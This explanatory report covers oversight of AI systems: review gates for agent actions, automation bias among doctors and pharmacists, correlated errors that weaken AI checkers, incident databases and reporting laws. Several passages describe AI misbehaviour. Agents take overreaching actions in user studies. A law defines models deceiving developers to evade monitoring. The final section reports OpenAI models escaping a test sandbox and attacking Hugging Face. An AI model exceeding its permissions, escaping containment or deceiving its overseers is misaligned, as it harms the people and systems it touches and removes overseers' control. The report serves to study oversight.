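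One group had to approve or block each of the assistant's 18 actions, and blocked 60% of the seven that were overreach. They probably did better than Anthropic's testers partly because more than a third of the actions were overreach, and because the prompts described each action in plain language. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some of their approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would want.

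In a second group, an AI model allowed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54% of those seven and allowed the other three, which the task required. If the software had automatically refused all 10, it would have blocked all seven but also the three required actions.

A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps they felt their rules already protected them. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

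In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often very confident. Some had run generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Review gates also cover advice, as when a doctor reads an AI model's diagnosis before making her own decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers can measure it by deliberately including wrong advice.

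In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

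That average includes the three cases in which the second group also got good advice. If the wrong advice didn't affect those scores, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

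Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect advice from a supposed AI system also swayed people judging defendants in two simulations.

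The results look better when researchers don't plant errors in the AI's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, doctors changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

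In 48 of these cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Some of this gap may reflect harder questions, since the doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, but a list of references can evidently make a wrong answer more persuasive.

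Chanda and colleagues show that the assistant improved the doctors' answers, but a review gate is supposed to improve the AI's answers. Their figures imply that the assistant alone was right on roughly 87% of the 192 questions that three doctors had rated. The doctors' final answers were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study, so accepting every answer from the assistant might have produced better results than reviewing them. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of questions, but they provide no evidence that the doctors' review made the assistant's answers more accurate.

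### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires something close to a double check for high-risk AI systems. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although the doctors in Pakistan still deferred to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

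Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. A false match in those areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption could remove the second person where a mistake would do the most harm. The requirement still applies in any country without such a law.

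The rule does not apply yet. An amendment moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

The article doesn't define "separately". A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, says that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. The German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces the passage. Like two signatures on a drug chart, such a log doesn't prove that the second person formed her own view.

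Suppose a stadium is legally using such a system to find banned spectators, and it wrongly matches 100 people to the list. A guard working alone would wrongly confirm 30 of them. If a second guard's mistakes are independent of the first's, both guards would wrongly confirm 9. Under the handbook's formula for high dependence, the second guard would confirm 65% of the first guard's 30 mistakes, so 19 or 20 innocent people would be stopped at the gate. If she always copied the first guard, all 30 would be stopped.

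"Separately" must mean at least that neither guard can see the other's decision before recording her own. Software can enforce this easily, which no hospital can do on a crowded ward. This rule would also stop one guard from talking the other out of a correct doubt, as some nurses did in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues. Under the article, one guard's refusal is enough to prevent action.

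Both guards would still start from the machine's match, so it would influence them both. The stadium could hide the system's confidence score and ask each guard which of several similar faces, if any, matches the camera image. This would take longer, and the article doesn't clearly require it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight remains difficult to define and to test for.

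### Deciding before seeing the answer

ISMP's advice for nurses suggests that reviewers should reach their own answer first, but the best direct test of this in medicine found no benefit. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups among 70 American doctors. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first and could then revise it. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. The group that saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect patients.

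The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who answered first may often have been defending a worse answer. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes. A hospital that wants the best average answer from a very accurate model has little reason to make doctors answer first. The case for doing so is stronger when the check is meant to stop rare, serious mistakes, but that case rests mostly on the evidence about priming in people.

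Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time when the AI was given them first, and 3% of the time when it was not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to withhold the doctor's opinion from the AI, and the AI's from the doctor, until both are complete.

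Engineers can't predict every command an agent will run, but they can decide beforehand which folders it may change and how much it may spend. These limits have to be definite, because the people who wrote rules in Yan's study mostly chose "ask" and then approved the requests they got.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A person who reviews each one for 30 seconds needs more than eight hours and, at the rate of Anthropic's testers, would catch one or two of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 19 actions, 9 dangerous and 10 safe. She can spend five minutes on each and finish in about an hour and a half. Nearly half of the actions she sees are dangerous, so she has good reason to pay attention.

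The filter has missed one dangerous action, which no person will see. As in Yan's second group, the reviewer can only reduce the protection the filter would give by blocking all 19 actions. Her job is to release the safe ones, so the software should block each one unless she gives a reason for releasing it.

Reviewing plans instead of individual commands also reduces the number of decisions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. Approving a plan is much safer if the software blocks any action outside it.

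The content of the approval prompt also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends making an action's consequences clearer, including whether anyone can reverse it. An engineer learns much more from "deletes 4,200 customer records, no other copy exists" than from the raw command. The agent's explanation is less useful and may mislead her. Anthropic hides it from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and a company could test hiding it from human reviewers too.

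Some decisions don't need human approval. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This is like taking the stronger morphine syringe off the ward, and it works even when everyone is tired. An agent that pays invoices must have access to money, so this isn't always possible.

### Planting errors to measure the gate

A company can test how well its reviewers catch errors by seeding their work with known errors that can do no damage if approved. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's test also used seeded errors, but only once per person and outside real work.

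The catch rate on seeded errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch a share c of the seeded errors, then:

real errors missed = real errors caught × (1 − c) / c

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors in a month and also refuse 30 actions that turn out to have been dangerous. They have probably missed about 20 other dangerous actions (30 × 0.4 / 0.6). The estimate is too low if the seeded errors are easier to spot than the real ones. That is likely if someone invents them in a hurry, so it would be better to use copies of past incidents.

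A handful of seeded errors is too few to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. A team can collect 200 results over a few months, but one person may not see enough seeded errors for a fair personal score. Using the results to punish people would also give them a reason to refuse everything, or to look for seeded errors instead of real dangers.

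Seeding errors may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it, because errors become less rare and reviewers can learn straight away what they missed. In the monitoring experiments, people stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own performance. If seeding does improve performance, the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues.

### Time and authority to refuse

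In the multidisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list reviewers' time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that a badly designed approval step creates an illusion of control by making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to do so. They draw this argument from many earlier studies, but there is much less direct evidence for it than for the effect of repeated prompts.

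It fits the dalteparin case, though, in which nurses doubted the dose and gave it anyway. An engineer who doubts a command at six in the evening, with a customer waiting, needs to know she may refuse it without proving she is right. She also needs someone to ask and an easy way to rule out a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't propose a slightly different command a minute later.

Seeded errors can also show a company that the weak point is a manager, for example when an engineer refuses a planted command and her manager tells her to let it through.

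## Using AI as the second checker

At a review gate, a person checks the work of an AI system. Software can also take the second nurse's place and check the work of a person or another AI model. Or it can choose which cases a person reviews.

| Arrangement | What the software sees | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI checks a person | The same X-ray, prescription or pill bottle that the person saw | The software asks the person to reconsider, or sends the case to other people |
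| AI checks another AI | The first model's answer or proposed action | The software blocks the action, takes a vote among several models or asks a person |
| AI decides which cases a person sees | Every case | Nobody finds out about a disagreement over the cases it passes, because no person looks at them |

### Reading mammograms

Breast cancer screening already has a double check that is closer to independent than most checks on hospital wards. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may have to settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Most mammograms show no cancer, and radiologists are in short supply.

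The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace part of this double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

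The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

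| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the most they would accept. This is good evidence that the programme could do without much of its second reading, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

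The higher catch rate comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or about 0.6 fewer at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. So without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still have helped, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm.

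MASAI's software both sorted the examinations and helped the radiologists read them, so the trial can't show how much each job contributed. Seeing the software's marks also primes a radiologist, so the check isn't independent. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than double reading alone. This design is better for catching what people miss, but it doesn't save a radiologist's time.

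### Checking prescriptions and pills

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 213 past prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. For each prescription, one junior pharmacist worked unaided and another saw the model's alerts. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate, mostly because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. The junior pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 (55%) unaided and 61 (98%) with the model, and reviews with the model took about half the time.

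The model alone flagged all 62, along with 15 prescriptions that were fine. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of these false alarms, accepted the other 5 and wrongly dismissed one real problem. Their review made the results more precise, but the model had missed no errors, so the study can't show what would happen to one it overlooked. The study used only two pharmacists, both with less than three years' experience, and none of the prescriptions contained a dangerous drug interaction. Errors were also unusually common. About 80% of the model's alerts were correct, but Liu and colleagues calculate that this would drop to 35% if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

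Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 91 prescribing scenarios and got a different result in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. Pharmacists working with a language model found about 32% more drug-related problems than pharmacists alone, while the model alone did worse than the pharmacists, according to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*. The pharmacists and the model must have missed somewhat different problems, which is what makes a second check useful.

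Software that checks a person's work can show its assessment only when it conflicts with the person's decision. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 American pharmacists compare pictures of pills with prescriptions. One version of the software showed the AI's assessment from the start. Another showed it only if it conflicted with the pharmacist's decision, then prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change that decision. Trust in the AI fell most when this second version challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted the pills.

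Such challenges could be common even with accurate software. Suppose a pharmacist checks 10,000 bottles, 100 of which contain the wrong pills, and misses 10 of those. If the software is right 98.5% of the time and its errors are independent of hers, it will challenge nearly all of her 10 misses, but also about 150 of her correct decisions. She would soon learn that the software is usually wrong when it disagrees with her, and might start to dismiss its challenges.

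Cameras can check drugs before they reach the patient. In 2024 a head-worn camera detected 99.6% of vial swaps, in which someone draws up a drug from the wrong vial, with a specificity of 98.8% (University of Washington, *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors*). Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues built a version for about $100 and tried it in eight surgical sessions in Uganda (*Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection*, 2026). It ran reliably, but they didn't measure how many errors it caught.

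### Cases that nobody sees

When software chooses which prescriptions a pharmacist reviews, staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that a prescription is safe. Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, argue that this moves the risk elsewhere without removing it. Their paper is an editorial and does not measure that risk. Measurements are scarce because someone has to review the prescriptions that the software passed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the study of three alert levels, could not include such a review, so nobody knows how many bad prescriptions that system let through.

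MASAI avoided the problem by having a radiologist read every mammogram, whatever its score, and then waiting to see which women developed cancer. A pharmacy usually can't wait for harm to appear, but it could mix some unflagged prescriptions into the pharmacist's queue without identifying them, so that she has to judge each one on its merits.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second AI model is cheap, and companies already use models to check other models, like the classifier that stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But the check is only useful if the second model catches what the first gets wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement:

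both wrong = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, 1% of false statements are accepted by both. If ρ is 0.3, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, so the second model misses 37% of the first one's errors instead of 10%. When the two error rates are equal, ρ is the same as d, the degree of dependence between two nurses.

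Models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among another 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as to models. But a second model that makes the same mistake as the first won't catch it, whatever the reason they agree.

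Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had models grade other models' answers, and the graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one grader from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

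Results from 2026 suggest that newer models still have this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

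k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Panels of people were worth four to six votes, but Kohli simulated the panels from pooled answers, which probably made them look more independent than real ones.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key might be wrong for a few of those problems. But if the figure is right, comparing models two at a time makes a large panel look safer than it is. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models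 was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Making a machine checker more independent

The easiest ways to vary AI checkers do the least to make them independent. Kohli reworded the instructions and varied the randomness of the models' answers, but the panel was still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds, and found that the second added only about a tenth as much as an independent judge would.

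Choosing a checker from a different developer, which is the usual advice, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the combination of models whose errors differed most gained 10 percentage points from its second stage, compared with 3 for the combination whose errors were most alike. A company should therefore measure how often its checker misses the first model's actual errors, rather than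 assume that a model from a different developer is independent.

Different training data might help more, but none of these studies varied the data alone. Giving the checker different information at the time of the check looks more promising. Liu and colleagues ran their model on the same 213 prescriptions with and without the official leaflets for the drugs. It made false claims about 42 prescriptions without the leaflets and 10 with them, avoiding the error in 33 of the original 42. That implies a d of about 0.18, well below the 0.5 for high dependence, even though the same model did both reviews. However, Liu and colleagues were testing accuracy rather than a second check, and the numbers are small.

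A checker can also use a different method, such as a fixed rule. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a simple program can detect the contradiction without doing any arithmetic. Depending on the test, the rule exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. It can't detect an error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

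A stricter option is a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A persuasive explanation therefore has no effect on it. None of the studies above tested one as a second checker. Like the dose limits in smart pumps, a proof checker wouldn't detect that someone had recorded the wrong weight.

### Advantages over a tired colleague

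Even a second checker that makes some of the same mistakes as the first may be better than an exhausted person. Manual prescription review depends on the pharmacist's skill, experience and condition that day, and a daily workload can reach thousands of prescriptions, according to *Performance of large language models in prescription review*. Software performs as well on the last prescription of the day as on the first if neither the software nor the mix of prescriptions has changed.

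AI can also check every prescription. The 213 prescriptions in Liu and colleagues' study were a 0.1% sample, the share that Chinese rules required the hospital to review, so the hospital had issued about 213,000 in two months. The model took 15 to 30 seconds per prescription on ordinary hardware, so one machine could check them all in 37 to 74 days. But it would flag about 77,000, and pharmacists would need more than 1,400 hours to review those at the study's average of 1.12 minutes each.

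Finally, a hospital can test software repeatedly on the same cases. A radiologist who retakes a test may remember the images, and radiologists differ from one another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of the mammography software on past examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, giving its top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

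## How AI incidents come to light

Researchers can count an AI system's mistakes in a test because they already know the right answers. Once the system is in use, somebody has to notice a mistake and report it. In hospitals, the person who reports a mistake is usually a nurse who fills in a form, while most AI incidents become known through journalists.

### What feeds the databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public accounts of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a March 2025 copy of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent in only one report,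 and the most active were current or former editors, so the contents depend heavily on what a few people read. By mid-November 2026 the highest incident number was 1828, though the true total may be slightly lower because editors merge duplicates.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and almost fully automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents (which did harm), hazards (which plausibly could) or neither. Only 10 to 30 of these are incidents or hazards. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit reports.

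The third large collection is AIAAIC, which stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Its editors select entries by hand from public sources, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), and the public can submit reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 1,478 AIAAIC entries, though the repository may contain more.

At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, but many were not cases of harm. The hazards dated 1 December included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry classed as an incident combined a real breach of Canadian government networks with a test in which AI models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian breach apparently also had its own entry.

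The AI Incident Database is stricter about what it includes. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to record near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The guide also treats human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so an engineer who refuses a dangerous command at a review gate might count as a built-in safeguard. The near miss would then stay out of the database even if she published it.

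### Why the counts can't give failure rates

The number of hospital reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them staff report. For AI, the number of events also depends on how much people use the system:

reports = uses × harm per use × capture rate

A rise in reports could come from any of the three. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them for conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

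Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and those in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a much smaller rise in the number of such conversations with a bad response, from 2.4 million to 4 million. They also estimated that the total number of such conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

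These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own models to every chatbot. The figures for bad responses also come from especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The downward trend could still be right if the error is similar in both years. Mengesha and colleagues' own model gives a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

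The example also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one incident. Removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's 77 entries for 2025 left three individual cases. In the AI Incident Database, one of the 12 entries for that year was about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Those 12 entries represent either 12 cases or between 10,000 and 110,000, depending on how an analyst treats such entries.

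The capture rate also changes, and not always in the same direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI increases coverage of its failures, but journalists lose interest in a kind of failure once it becomes routine. For example, the hundredth lawyer to cite a court case invented by a chatbot is less newsworthy than the first. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger.

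Editors' choices also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton, the database's editor, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then searched the local press for earlier cases that the foreign media had missed. His search made the record more complete, but a map of incidents by country would now make Kosovo look unusually dangerous. He warns readers not to interpret such clusters as frequencies.

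Comparisons between companies have similar problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. It warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI's products have hundreds of millions of users and attract constant press attention, so the company would probably rank near the top even if its products were safer than its competitors'.

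The two-list method that researchers use to estimate unrecorded hospital harm doesn't solve this problem, because all three databases depend mainly on published news. They are likely to record many of the same headline incidents and to miss those that nobody publicised. A large overlap would therefore make the databases look nearly complete even if many incidents never reached the press.

Several users of the data accept this limit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies epidemic-tracking methods to the AI Incident Database and describes the results as patterns of reporting, not true incident rates. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also presents its findings as trends in coverage.

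News stories also rarely explain why a system failed. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged official responses from the organisations involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one. They contrast this with Carl Macrae's study of the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. Macrae, who had criticised hospitals for collecting reports without investigating them enough, identified 24 sources of risk in that case. He could do so because transport investigators had published detailed findings, but most AI incidents have no such investigation.

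The databases still show what kinds of harm occur. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. In one incident, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A school considering similar software can learn from this case that a person should look at the image before anyone calls the police, even without knowing how often the software makes such mistakes.

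### What companies must report

Laws could fill some of the gaps by requiring companies to report incidents that journalists never hear about, but the three main laws cover only a small part of what the databases collect.

California's law, SB 53, applies to the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, they must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

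- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The fourth category doesn't require any harm, so it covers some near misses. But it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

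New York's RAISE Act originally defined a safety incident by reference to much greater damage, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in losses. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less than California allows, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as the face-recognition software in the stadium example. A "serious incident" is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

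| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The largest frontier developers | The largest frontier developers | Companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure |
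| Near misses | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same definition as California | Not covered |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which describes the same amendment that delayed the two-person rule for biometric identification. Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

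Suppose the stadium's software wrongly matches a spectator to the list of banned people, both guards confirm the match, and they turn her away. Under the EU definition, this could be a serious incident if it breached her fundamental rights. It would not be one in California or New York, because nobody was injured and there was no catastrophic risk. If the second guard rejects the match, none of the three laws requires a report, although the software made the same mistake. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, California and New York would not require a report either. The EU would require one only if the agent counted as a high-risk system and the damage counted as serious.

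Most of the harm that American hospitals failed to record fell outside what they had decided to count, and these definitions are likely to have a similar effect. It makes sense to keep them fairly narrow, because a regulator could not read a report about every wrong answer from a chatbot. But near misses offer a chance to learn before anyone is hurt, and the laws leave out nearly all of them.

The reports that companies do file may not reach the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially submit reports to California's emergency services office. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports in the EU go to different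 authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

### The July 2026 disclosures

Companies do not always notice right away when their own models cause a serious incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

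The organisation that was attacked therefore noticed before OpenAI, whose models were responsible. A less watchful victim might not have noticed, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI would then have found out.

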